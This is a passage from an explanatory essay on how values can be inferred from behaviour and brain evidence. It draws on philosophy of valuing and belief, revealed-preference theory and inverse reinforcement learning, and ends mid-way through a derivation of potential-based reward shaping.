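# Inferring what an agent values from its behaviour, and what brain evidence adds

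## What it takes to infer a value from behaviour

People attribute values to one another in everyday life, and economists, psychologists, doctors and AI engineers do so in their work. Values can't be observed directly, so we infer them from what an agent does, what it says if it can speak, and how it reacts when things go well or badly. This is difficult because a single act usually has several possible causes. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have also gathered evidence from the brain, mostly from scans and from patients with brain damage. It is still unclear how much this evidence adds to a good record of behaviour.

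Suppose a woman says she values her health and walks for half an hour every day after lunch. Her walking is consistent with what she says, but it would look the same if she did it out of habit, because she liked the path along the river, or to please her partner. Asking her again doesn't settle the question, since people can be wrong about their own reasons.

A change in her circumstances helps show what causes her to keep taking the walk if different causes would lead her to respond differently. Watching the same walk for more days adds little evidence.

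| What changes | Concern for health | Habit | Liking for the route | Wish to please her partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor says swimming would do her more good | She switches to swimming | She still sets out after lunch | She keeps walking | She does whichever her partner favours |
| She moves to another town | She looks for a new walk | The walk lapses, at least for a while | She misses the river and may not replace the walk | She carries on if her partner still cares |
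| A flood closes the river path | She walks along the main road | She heads for the path anyway | She waits for it to reopen | She walks along the main road |
| Her partner goes away for a month | She keeps walking | She keeps walking | She keeps walking | The walks thin out |

No single change separates all four explanations, but a few changes together nearly do. The doctor's advice is informative because it offers the same result by other means. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of Tom, who has a beer after work because he wants to get drunk; if that is his reason, another drink with the same effect will do. A habit depends more on the setting than on the result. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reviewed experiments from his own laboratory and concluded that habits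 depend more on context than goal-directed actions do, and that a change of context can make a habitual action goal-directed again. The move to another town is informative because it changes the context.

The explanations can be true together. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* calls a strict division between habitual and goal-directed behaviour unlikely in humans. A person who cares about her health may make walking a habit so that she no longer has to decide each day. So habit may correctly explain today's walk and still leave open whether she values her health.

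### Valuing, wanting and preferring

Wanting something means feeling moved towards it at a given moment. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which observers usually infer from choices. Valuing is a lasting attitude of treating something as important, and it shows in action, feeling and deliberation.

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) gives the classic argument for distinguishing valuing from wanting. Watson, a philosopher, wanted to explain how someone, such as a kleptomaniac, can act intentionally but not freely. He argues that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. These are usually the same, but they can differ. For example, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

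Some such desires come from upbringing rather than sudden impulse. A man raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it even though he sees no reason to stay in his marriage. Watson points out that such attitudes are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. The walker might have grown up in a house where sitting still in the afternoon counted as laziness. She would then feel bad about missing a walk without seeing anything good in walking, and an observer would be wrong to infer from her guilt that she values her health.

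Watson distinguishes an agent's valuational system from her motivational system. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yields her judgment of what to do all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves her to act. A free agent's judgment governs her actions, while a kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates independently of her judgment.

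Values are hard to infer from behaviour alone because valuing something partly consists in wanting it, and wanting it partly consists in being disposed to try to get it. Watson himself says that it won't be easy to draw his distinction between wanting and valuing "in behavioral terms". Specifying more exactly what the person wants doesn't help. She may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and the want has the same object in each case but a different source.

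He does accept that if a person were never inclined to act on an alleged value, even when circumstances called for it, that would count against the claim that she holds it. So it seems easier to refute a claimed value from behaviour than to establish one, because an inclination to act might come from a mere desire.

Watson's 1975 paper mistakenly treats valuing as a kind of judging good. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, quotes him conceding in 1987 that he had conflated the two. Kubala adds that people judge many things good that they don't care about, and value things that they would not call good, such as a trashy television show that they look forward to, watch every week and would be sorry to lose. He is arguing against Samuel Scheffler, who had proposed four conditions for valuing something: a belief that it is good, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a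 sense that those emotions are appropriate, and a tendency to treat it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. Kubala would keep the last three and drop the belief. If he is right, the walker's statement that health is good is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to value it, and most of the evidence has to come from what she feels and does.

### Why the evidence takes time

An observer can't see any of Scheffler's last three conditions in one afternoon. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, sort the tendencies that go with valuing into behavioural, emotional and deliberative ones. For the walker, these would be going out in poor weather, being upset by a bad blood test, and thinking about her health when she chooses between two jobs. Philosophers disagree over whether the value consists in these tendencies (the surface account) or in a mental representation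 that normally causes them (the layer account). Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, describes valuing as a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations that is more stable than a mere preference. An observer needs more than one occasion to see such a pattern, and needs occasions of several kinds to tell whether it is coordinated.

In Kubala's main example, Rafael thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. Then, while living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he gets caught up in it, watches the matches in pubs and is crushed when Germany loses the final. He may have come to value football, or only the excitement around the tournament. Kubala suggests seeing what Rafael does once the tournament is over. If he still follows matches and cares who wins, he probably values football itself.

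A long record will also contain lapses, which by themselves are weak evidence that a person lacks a value. On Jahn and Beck's surface account, a person needs the characteristic tendencies only "to a sufficient degree", and a representation of the value could also persist through a bad week. People also very often fail to act on sincere intentions to exercise. *Reinforcing implementation intentions with imagery increases physical activity habit strength and behaviour* cites failure rates of 68% among people who intend to become active and 29% among those who intend to stay active. It would be odd to conclude that the 68% never cared about their health.

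How she reacts to the lapse is more informative. A reviewer of Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers a person who judges something valuable but has little wish to pursue it and little regret when it doesn't happen. One may fairly doubt that she values it. The reviewer adds that the mismatch could instead be frailty, meaning that she does value the thing but her feelings don't follow her judgment. A few more months of observation might show which explanation is right, although even a long record can fit more than one.

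### Three things "more reliable" can mean

The claim that brain evidence helps us attribute values more reliably can mean at least three things: that we can predict new behaviour better, that repeated measurements give more stable results, or that we can better distinguish between rival explanations. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Prediction is the easiest to check. The woman's step counter log would be enough to predict next Tuesday's walk quite well, without any account of why she walks. Predictions from the log would be worse in a situation unlike any it covers, and an account of her values should help there. People care about far more than their actions can show, so an observer has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. de Font-Reaulx (2025), writing about AI systems in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this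 the value generalization problem. He proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the woman badly wants to see her grandchildren grow up, that is some reason to think she cares about her health, whether or not she walks.

A measure is stable if it gives the same answer when the thing measured has not changed, and picks up the change when it has. A Swiss trial measured almost exactly the walker's routine. *HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) had 24 inactive adults choose a daily cue, such as the end of lunch, and take a brisk 15-minute walk after it for 105 days. Each evening the participants rated how automatic the walk had become, on four statements such as "I do without thinking". The ratings were fairly dependable at detecting change within one person, with a reliability of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeating the walk strengthened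 the habit, though how the habit developed differed widely from person to person. But even a dependable automaticity score measures only automaticity, which could be high or low in someone who values her health.

The walking example calls for a test that can distinguish between its four explanations, and researchers often don't run one. *Exercise Habits in Older Adults* reviewed 25 studies of "exercise habits" and found none that measured habit strength or automaticity with a validated instrument. Most recorded how regularly people exercised, which is the one fact that all four explanations share.

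Even a test designed to distinguish habit from desire can fail. The usual laboratory test for habit first trains people to press keys for rewards, then makes one reward unattractive and checks whether they keep pressing for it. In some earlier studies, people ate one of the reward foods until they were full. Most kept pressing the key for that food, which the researchers took as a sign of habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with money, in which the devalued reward meant a loss, and analysed data from 107 students. Habit-like pressing was much rarer in this version, and it was more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well. Similarly, if the walker keeps walking after the doctor's advice about swimming, that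 points to habit only if she believed the doctor.

### What brain evidence would have to add

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) describes a typical study of value. People choose between items or rate them, and researchers work out from those answers how much each item is worth to each person. The researchers then look for brain regions whose activity varies with that worth.

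One such region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Its activity varies with how much an option is worth to a person at the time of choice, whether the option is food, a consumer good or money. Neuroscientists call this worth subjective value, which is not the same as a lasting value.

A lesion is an area of brain tissue damaged by, for instance, a stroke or the removal of a tumour. Researchers compare patients who have damage in a given region with people who don't, to see which abilities are impaired. This can show whether the region is necessary for a task, whereas a scan shows only that it is active during the task.

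Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say exactly when any of this helps. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that concern for health keeps the walk going, and $R$ the rival hypothesis that the wish to please her partner does. Let $B$ be the behavioural evidence and $N$ the neural evidence. In odds form the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H\mid B,N)}{P(R\mid B,N)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B\mid R)}\times\frac{P(N\mid H,B)}{P(N\mid R,B)}$$

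The left side is the odds of $H$ against $R$ after all the evidence. The right side multiplies the starting odds by a factor for the behaviour and then by a factor for the brain evidence, given the behaviour. If this last factor is 1, the brain evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the scan looks; any other value means the scan has supplied incremental evidence.

In this example with invented numbers, the woman is at first equally likely to be walking for her health or to please her partner. Her partner then goes away for a month, and she keeps walking. The probability of that is 0.6 if she walks for her health and 0.2 if she walks to please her partner, so the odds become 3 to 1 for health, a probability of 75%. Later, in a scanner, her vmPFC responds strongly to a photograph of the river path. She would value the walk for either reason, so the response is about equally likely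 under both, and the odds stay at about 3 to 1.

Evidence that is informative by itself can also add nothing once the behaviour is known. Suppose a brain signal depends only on whether a person would keep walking with her partner away, and appears in 80% of those who would and 20% of those who wouldn't. Before the partner leaves, the signal has a probability of 0.56 on the health hypothesis (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 0.32 on the rival (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), so finding it would move the odds from even to 1.75 to 1. After the month, we know she kept walking, so the signal has a probability of 0.8 on both hypotheses and the odds remain 3 to 1 whether or not it is found. A study could correctly report that the signal distinguishes people who would keep walking from those who wouldn't, but the signal would not help someone who had already watched her for the month.

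To do better, a signal has to provide evidence about why she walks beyond what her conduct already provides. If the signal were twice as likely under the health hypothesis, even among people who had behaved exactly as she did, the odds would go to 6 to 1, or about 86%. To find such a signal, researchers would need to study people who behave alike but have different motives, and they would need to know each person's motive. Learning those motives would probably require a much longer behavioural record for each participant. The scan would then be most useful for people outside the study whose own records are short.

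## Is a value a pattern of behaviour or a state that causes it?

Whether a brain signal can help show what the walker values depends partly on what valuing is. On the surface account, valuing her health consists in having certain tendencies, while on the layer account it is a mental state that causes them. Jahn and Beck don't argue for either account, but they object that philosophers and economists often rely on one without noticing.

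A disposition is a tendency that shows only under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve in water. On the surface account, a person can fail to value something because she lacks too many of the characteristic dispositions, or because she lacks a whole class of them, such as all the emotional ones. She can also fail to value it because her dispositions are so weak that they rarely show when the occasion arises, like someone who hardly ever considers a partner's needs when making plans.

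On the layer account, the state that represents a thing as valuable might be a belief that there is good reason to pursue it, or a kind of desire. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Either way, the dispositions are evidence of the value without being part of it. Jahn and Beck see little point in requiring both the state and the dispositions. That would give up the main attraction of the layer account, which is that someone can keep a value after losing the dispositions.

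### Barak's decline

Jahn and Beck's main example is Barak, who lives with his partner Abby. At first he works hard to resolve tensions between them, shares her ups and downs, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Both accounts imply that he values the partnership. A surface theorist holds that his valuing consists in these dispositions, while a layer theorist infers from them that he has the right mental state.

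Then Barak has trouble at work, loses touch with close friends and develops health problems. He starts to forget what Abby needs, and her news affects him less. When they talk about it, he says he still values their partnership, and he is still willing to work on it. A layer theorist would probably agree with him, since his statement and his remaining dispositions are evidence of the underlying state. On the surface account, the answer is unclear. Surface theorists could disagree about how much a person may lose before he stops valuing something, or about whether valuing comes in degrees.

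Finally, Barak becomes severely depressed. He loses almost all the dispositions characteristic of valuing the partnership, but he would still say sincerely that he values it. On the surface account, he no longer values it. A layer theorist can say that he still does and treat his statement as sufficient evidence, much as many philosophers treat a sincere "I believe it" as sufficient evidence of a belief. But the layer account allows this verdict without requiring it. If the representation has faded and Barak is speaking from memory or loyalty, he has lost the value on this account too.

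One objection to the surface verdict is that depression merely masks Barak's dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break when someone drops the box. If a drug lifted his depression and his concern for Abby came back, it would be natural to say that he had never lost it. Jahn and Beck reply that the disposition to give special weight to a partner's needs is different from the disposition to do so while not depressed. Barak lacks the first, which they consider essential to valuing a partnership. They admit that a surface theorist could choose the second instead, because it is disputed which dispositions are characteristic of valuing. For anyone who chooses the second, the example can be changed to a man who is worn down and broken but not clinically depressed.

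This reply keeps the two accounts distinct, but it leaves the surface theorist with a difficult choice about which dispositions count. If depression excuses missing dispositions, then exhaustion, stress and temptation might excuse them too, and with enough excuses almost anyone values almost anything. A principled limit would have to specify the conditions in which a person's true dispositions show. Jahn and Beck, discussing a similar move in economics, suspect that this line would be hard to draw without assuming something very like a layer account. The choice also affects what counts as evidence. If the second disposition is the right one, Barak's behaviour after he recovers is evidence about what he valued while he was ill.

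### The same dispute about belief

Philosophers of mind have had much of this argument about belief. Eric Schwitzgebel defends dispositionalism, the counterpart of the surface account. His example in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. On his view, to believe this is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically does, for example to go to the fridge when you want a beer and to be surprised if you find none. His view is broader than the old behaviourist one, which allowed only outward behaviour, because it includes feelings such as surprise.

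Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend representationalism, the view that a belief is a stored mental representation. This view is the counterpart of the layer account. Jahn and Beck explain the disagreement by asking whether a teacher believes that girls and boys can be equally good at maths. She readily says so, but in class she consistently overestimates the boys and underestimates the girls, and she has to force herself to show appreciation for the girls' work.

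Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear answer, and that a good theory of belief should leave the case unclear. Dispositionalism leaves it unclear because the teacher has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. He argues that a stored representation, by contrast, is either there or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that she may have two conflicting representations, one available to the system that controls what she says and the other to the system that guides how she treats her pupils. This would explain her behaviour, whereas the dispositionalist only describes her mixed dispositions. But the explanation works only if people have two such systems with access to different representations, and dispositionalists dispute the evidence for that.

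A claim about stored representations can also predict behaviour. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than 127, but it would be odd if she stored a separate representation for every such number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that she need not, since she can infer the second claim from the first. Inference takes time, so she should be slower to judge the second claim true. A layer theorist about values could look for a similar difference, for instance by testing whether the walker judges that her health matters more quickly than she judges that some consequence of it does.

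Their other main argument is that a disposition needs a mental event to produce an action, just as a fragile glass needs something to hit it before it breaks. They say the natural candidate for this event is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could deny that beliefs cause anything, but would then have trouble explaining inference, in which holding some beliefs leads a person to form another.

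Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, answers that representationalists commit themselves to more cognitive architecture than the evidence supports. One of his objections is that it is unclear which representations are supposed to cause the behaviour. The same difficulty arises in explaining the walker's behaviour. Her walk might depend on a representation of health as valuable, of her grandchildren growing up, or of what the doctor said, or on several of these at once. Still, Schwitzgebel's position depends partly on the current state of the science, since he has written that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science one day found the structure that makes up a belief.

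Jahn and Beck conclude that the dispute is mostly about what we want the concept of belief to do. Representationalists want it for explanations in cognitive science. Dispositionalists want it to tell us how people will act when it matters, and to make us examine our own conduct before we claim a belief. This last aim creates a problem when applied to values. Suppose you adopt the surface account because you value self-examination, then examine yourself and find that you hardly have the dispositions of someone who values it. According to the surface account, you never valued self-examination, even though that was your reason for adopting the account.

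They also allow that both accounts may be right in different contexts, which seems sensible in Barak's case. Abby needs to know whether she can rely on him this month, and she also has reason to ask whether he still has any of his old concern for her.

### Patterns and predictions

If a value is a pattern in what people do, we need a way to tell whether the pattern is real or the observer's invention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one in "Real Patterns" (1991). He argued that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more compactly than by listing every item, even if the description contains some errors, and that the pattern exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. On his view, we should attribute to someone the beliefs and preferences that best predict the general trends in their behaviour.

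A year's record of the walker's lunchtimes, with 1 for a walk and 0 for none, takes 365 bits to list day by day. If she missed only 20 days, an observer could instead write "she walks every day" and list the exceptions. Picking out 20 days from 365 takes about 108 bits. A rule that mentions the weather might leave only 5 exceptions, which take about 36 bits, but the rule is longer. If it takes 72 bits more to state than "she walks every day", the two descriptions are the same length.

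Dennett accepts that two observers could choose different descriptions like these, each with its own errors, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is right. A layer theorist would disagree, at least about values, because the state that causes the walking might match only one of the descriptions. Jahn and Beck class Dennett's view as a sparse version of the surface account because it includes only behaviour, not dispositions to feel and deliberate.

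A compact description of what someone has done can still miss why she did it. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang imagines Peta and Peter, who are each eating an ice cream sandwich. Both think the sandwiches are delicious and a good source of vitamins. Peter comes for one every Sunday for those reasons, but Peta is eating hers to win a bet with her friends. She wants the sandwich and thinks it good, which is enough to count as valuing it under a thin definition. But her desire and her judgment merely occur together. Zhang calls this one-off valuing and doubts that it is really valuing.

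A surface theorist can explain the difference between Peter and Peta as long as the dispositions include what each would do in other circumstances. Without the bet, Peta would rarely go and get an ice cream sandwich. If health problems forced Peter to give up ice cream sandwiches, he would be upset. They have these dispositions now, even if nobody ever tests them. So the surface account doesn't reduce a person's values to what she has done so far.

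### Values that people can't accurately report

The layer theorist's verdict on the depressed Barak depends on Barak's own statement, and the philosopher John Doris gives reasons to be careful with such statements. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2016), he accepts psychological evidence that people are remarkably ignorant of themselves. Many philosophers think morally responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness, which would mean that people often lack such agency. Doris rejects this requirement and argues that people realise their values in their lives through conversation and collaboration with others, even though they often misunderstand themselves.

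In the book that the précis summarises, Doris associates values with desires that are fairly strong and lasting, and that help to justify the person's plans. The object of these desires matters for its own sake and is hard to replace. An observer can look for these features as well as listening to what the person reports. If Barak made plans around Abby for years and would never have accepted a substitute, those years are better evidence that he valued her then than anything he says now. They are weaker evidence that he still values her, since his behaviour has changed.

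One published reply to Doris compares people's misreports of their reasons to perceptual illusions. Illusions reveal the limits of perception without showing that it is mostly wrong, and the same may be true of errors about our reasons. If so, Barak's statement still carries some weight, though it seems risky to rely on it when almost all the other evidence is against it. The reply also criticises Doris for making too little use of what is known about agents' brains, which makes it hard for him to judge whether someone is responsible at the time of acting.

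Niemi and Graham (2018), in *Acknowledging and managing deep constraints on moral agency and the self*, describe Doris's agents as expressing their values under constraints that are always present. This makes it hard to know which behaviour expresses a value and which only reflects a constraint. Barak's silence at dinner might express indifference to Abby, or his illness might prevent him from doing more. Doris ties responsibility to behaviour that expresses values, so applying his theory requires making this distinction, but the theory alone doesn't provide a test for it.

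We also can't use blame to identify the behaviour that expresses what someone values. Murray, in *Why Value Values?*, objects that Doris has trouble explaining why people are responsible for mistakes and for forgetting things. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school may deserve blame even though his forgetting expresses nothing that he values. One such lapse is weak evidence of how much he cares for her. Repeated forgetting is stronger evidence, and when Barak began to forget Abby's needs, it was one of the first signs that his dispositions were weakening.

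### Looking inside the agent

Brain evidence would matter directly if Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire is right. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that moving people to act and pleasing them when they get what they want are only typical effects of desire, though philosophers have often defined desire by one of them. On his account, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward. When the person perceives or thinks that it has come about, that representation contributes to a learning signal in the brain's reward system. This signal strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. In humans, the reward system relies on dopamine.

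If Schroeder is right, two explanations of the walk would imply different responses in the walker's brain. If she desires her own health for its own sake, learning of a good blood test should contribute to the signal even if her partner will never hear of it. If she only wants to please her partner, the news should matter only so far as her partner would be glad. In practice, the result would be hard to interpret because she might have other reasons to welcome the news. Even a clear result would establish only a desire, which may not be a value. Watson's kleptomaniac, for example, presumably treats stealing as a reward even if he sees nothing good in it.

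Reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer program learns from rewards, offers a simple mathematical model of this kind of system. The agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The designer's assignment of rewards to situations, called the reward function, states what the agent is pursuing. In one basic method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward an action will lead to over time, and updates it after each step:

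$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose putting on her shoes brings the walker no reward but leads to a state in which the best action, going for the walk, has a Q-value of 10. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimate for putting on her shoes rises from 0 to 4.5 the first time and to 6.75 the second, and it approaches 9 if nothing else changes. So an action can have a high Q-value without bringing any reward itself, roughly as a person can value something as a means without valuing it for its own sake.

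The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that rewards would be an incomplete account of a person's values even if the brain were an excellent example of reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning can apply, something has to divide the world into states and actions. Aronowitz thinks that this division, called a state space, can contain values beyond those in the rewards.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the dietary laws, and her emotions and choices mostly agree with what she says. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still separates Shabbat from the rest of the week. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" instead might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values the life she left.

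Perhaps Masha's way of dividing things up merely reflects values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts that this can be true of an artificial agent. If engineers build one robot to trim hedges in a maze and another to find the way out, the first needs to represent the height of the hedges, while the second needs only a flat map. Someone who saw only these representations could guess each robot's purpose, but the representations contain no value beyond the reward, because the designers chose them to suit it.

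Human state spaces have other sources, such as language. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German often uses one verb for the whole movement. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at a change of direction. Aronowitz adds that a person would need a lot of effort to revise all her divisions every time her values changed, so we should expect old ones to remain.

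These experiments support the claim that current rewards don't fully determine how people divide up the world. Calling these divisions values is a further step. A French speaker who sees two events where a German speaker sees one doesn't seem to care about anything different. Masha's case is more persuasive because her question about lunch came from a religious value, but Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether past values survive in this way. Masha might only have kept a habit of thought. If she ate a cheeseburger by mistake and felt no unease, it would seem more natural to say that she no longer held the value, even though she still asked the question.

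### What a scan could show on each account

On the surface account, brain data can at most help to predict or detect dispositions. A scan might help to forecast whether Barak's concern for Abby will return, or suggest that someone is hiding that she is upset. But as Jahn and Beck note, a surface theorist doesn't need facts about the mechanism behind the dispositions to identify the value. If the walker had every relevant disposition to care for her health, no scan could show that she didn't value it.

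On the layer account, brain data could be evidence about the value itself, but a layer theorist need not expect each value to have its own brain region. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are confident that beliefs are representations, yet they think that attempts to match particular beliefs to particular brain areas have failed. If Aronowitz is right, part of what a person values may also lie in how she divides up her options, and measuring only her reward system would miss that part.

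Many behavioural welfare economists reason as though people's real values lay beneath their choices. Because choices are often inconsistent, these economists try to work out what a person would prefer without bias or the effects of context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued in 2016 that this method assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its preferences. They think psychology does not support this assumption. Jahn and Beck suggest basing the method on a person's dispositions instead. Someone who plans her meals carefully and worries about her blood pressure, but buys crisps at the station, has most of the dispositions of a person who values her health. An economist can then ask what she would buy if her choices matched the rest of her dispositions, without assuming that there is a rational agent inside her.

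To test the layer account on someone like Barak, researchers would first have to identify the representation. They could compare people like Barak in his good years, who value their partnerships on both accounts, with people who clearly don't value theirs. But the people in the first group have the dispositions as well as, supposedly, the representation, so a signal that separates the groups might track either. If the same signal appeared in Barak during his depression, a layer theorist would take it as evidence that he still valued the partnership, while a surface theorist could take it only as a sign that his old dispositions were likely to return.

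## What behaviour alone can and cannot determine

Economists usually study people's preferences through what they buy, without questioning them or scanning their brains. Paul Samuelson introduced this method, revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, the economist infers that she prefers the one she bought. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out how much an observer could learn from even a perfect record of behaviour.

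### Consistent and inconsistent choices

Suppose basket A holds three apples and one pear, and basket B holds one apple and three pears. When apples cost 2 each and pears cost 1, a shopper buys A for 7, although B would have cost 5. A week later apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys B for 7, although A would have cost 5.

If she always likes more fruit better than less, no stable preference fits both choices. In the first week she could have bought B and had 2 left over for another apple. She took A instead, so she likes A at least as much as B with an extra apple, and therefore more than B alone. In the second week she could have bought A with an extra pear but took B, so by the same reasoning she likes B more than A.

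The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) excludes every contradiction of this kind, including those that run through many baskets. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it by comparing costs. When a shopper buys a basket, she reveals a preference for it over any other basket that would have cost the same or less at the time. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less. GARP holds if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads from a basket back to itself.

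A utility function gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the shopper likes better. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with every good would explain all of them. To check this, let $p^t$ be the prices and $x^t$ the basket bought on occasion $t$. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

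$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }t.$$

For the shopper, the first week requires $u_B\le u_A-2\lambda^1$ and the second requires $u_A\le u_B-2\lambda^2$. Adding these inequalities gives $0\le-2(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

This result doesn't show why her choices were inconsistent. She bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, so perhaps she took a high price as a sign of quality. Her taste could also have changed during the week, or she might have shopped carelessly. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure how serious such inconsistencies are, in effect by the share of her money the shopper would have to be willing to waste. Here that share is 2/7, or about 29%. Researchers have since tested the consistency of people's choices after brain injury.

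She would have passed if she had made the opposite choices, buying B for 5 when apples were expensive and A for 5 when pears were expensive. In each week the other basket would have cost 7, more than she spent, so neither purchase would reveal a preference between A and B. With both $\lambda$s at 1, Afriat's inequalities would require only that $u_A$ and $u_B$ differ by no more than 2, so she could prefer either basket or be indifferent. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that when a consistent record leaves two baskets unranked, preferences that fit it can rank them either way.

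More purchases would let us rank more baskets, but no number of them would settle every question. Afriat's theorem also implies that any consistent record fits a concave utility function, roughly one in which each extra piece of fruit matters no more to her than the one before. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) concludes that no set of purchases could refute concavity by itself.

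A consistent record also doesn't show why she buys what she buys. Someone who spends half her money on each fruit out of habit will always satisfy GARP, because she buys the same baskets as someone who wants to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. The test also assumes that more is better. Without this assumption, any record would pass, since a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them.

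### Separating beliefs from values

The shopper knows what is in each basket, but people often have to estimate what will follow from a choice. An observer then has to infer both the estimate and how much the outcome is worth to them. Suppose the walker gives up lunch with her colleagues, which is worth 8 to her, to go for her walk. In the standard theory, she compares the value of the lunch with the expected value of the walk, which is the probability that it will bring a benefit multiplied by what the benefit is worth to her. If she is 90% sure of a benefit worth 10, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she is 30% sure of a benefit worth 30, it is 0.3 × 30 = 9. She walks in both cases, so an observer can't tell from her choice which case is true.

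Varying the effort the walk takes doesn't help much. If observers kept increasing the effort and saw her give up at exactly 9, they would know only that the probability multiplied by the value is 9. The benefit must be worth at least 9 to her, because a probability can't exceed 1, but it might be worth 90.

To separate what she believes from what she values, an observer has to change one while holding the other fixed. For example, someone could offer her the same benefit for certain at a price of 15. She would accept if it was worth 30 to her and refuse if it was worth 10. This works only if she believes the offer, so the observer no longer has to guess her original belief but does have to assume a simpler one. That assumption is often reasonable, as when the walker's own doctor tells her about swimming, but her choice alone doesn't show that it is true.

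### Recovering a reward function from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with actions that, unlike a purchase, matter mainly for what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the best policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed using it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

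Even if the agent always acts optimally and the observer knows its whole policy, many reward functions will fit. One that gives every state the same reward always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. They consider this ambiguity harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

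Other ambiguities matter more. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but some of the shortest routes pass through another square, y, and the agent would take the same routes if y also carried a smaller reward. The two explanations predict different behaviour in a maze where x is far away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a large family of rewards that can't be told apart. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help a program learn faster, sometimes with the unintended result that it learns to do something else. They asked which additions are safe. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The safe addition for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

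$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. Adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. An addition of any other form will change them for some environment and some original reward, apart from harmless rescaling.

The proof of safety is short. Each state's potential enters the total twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ remains:

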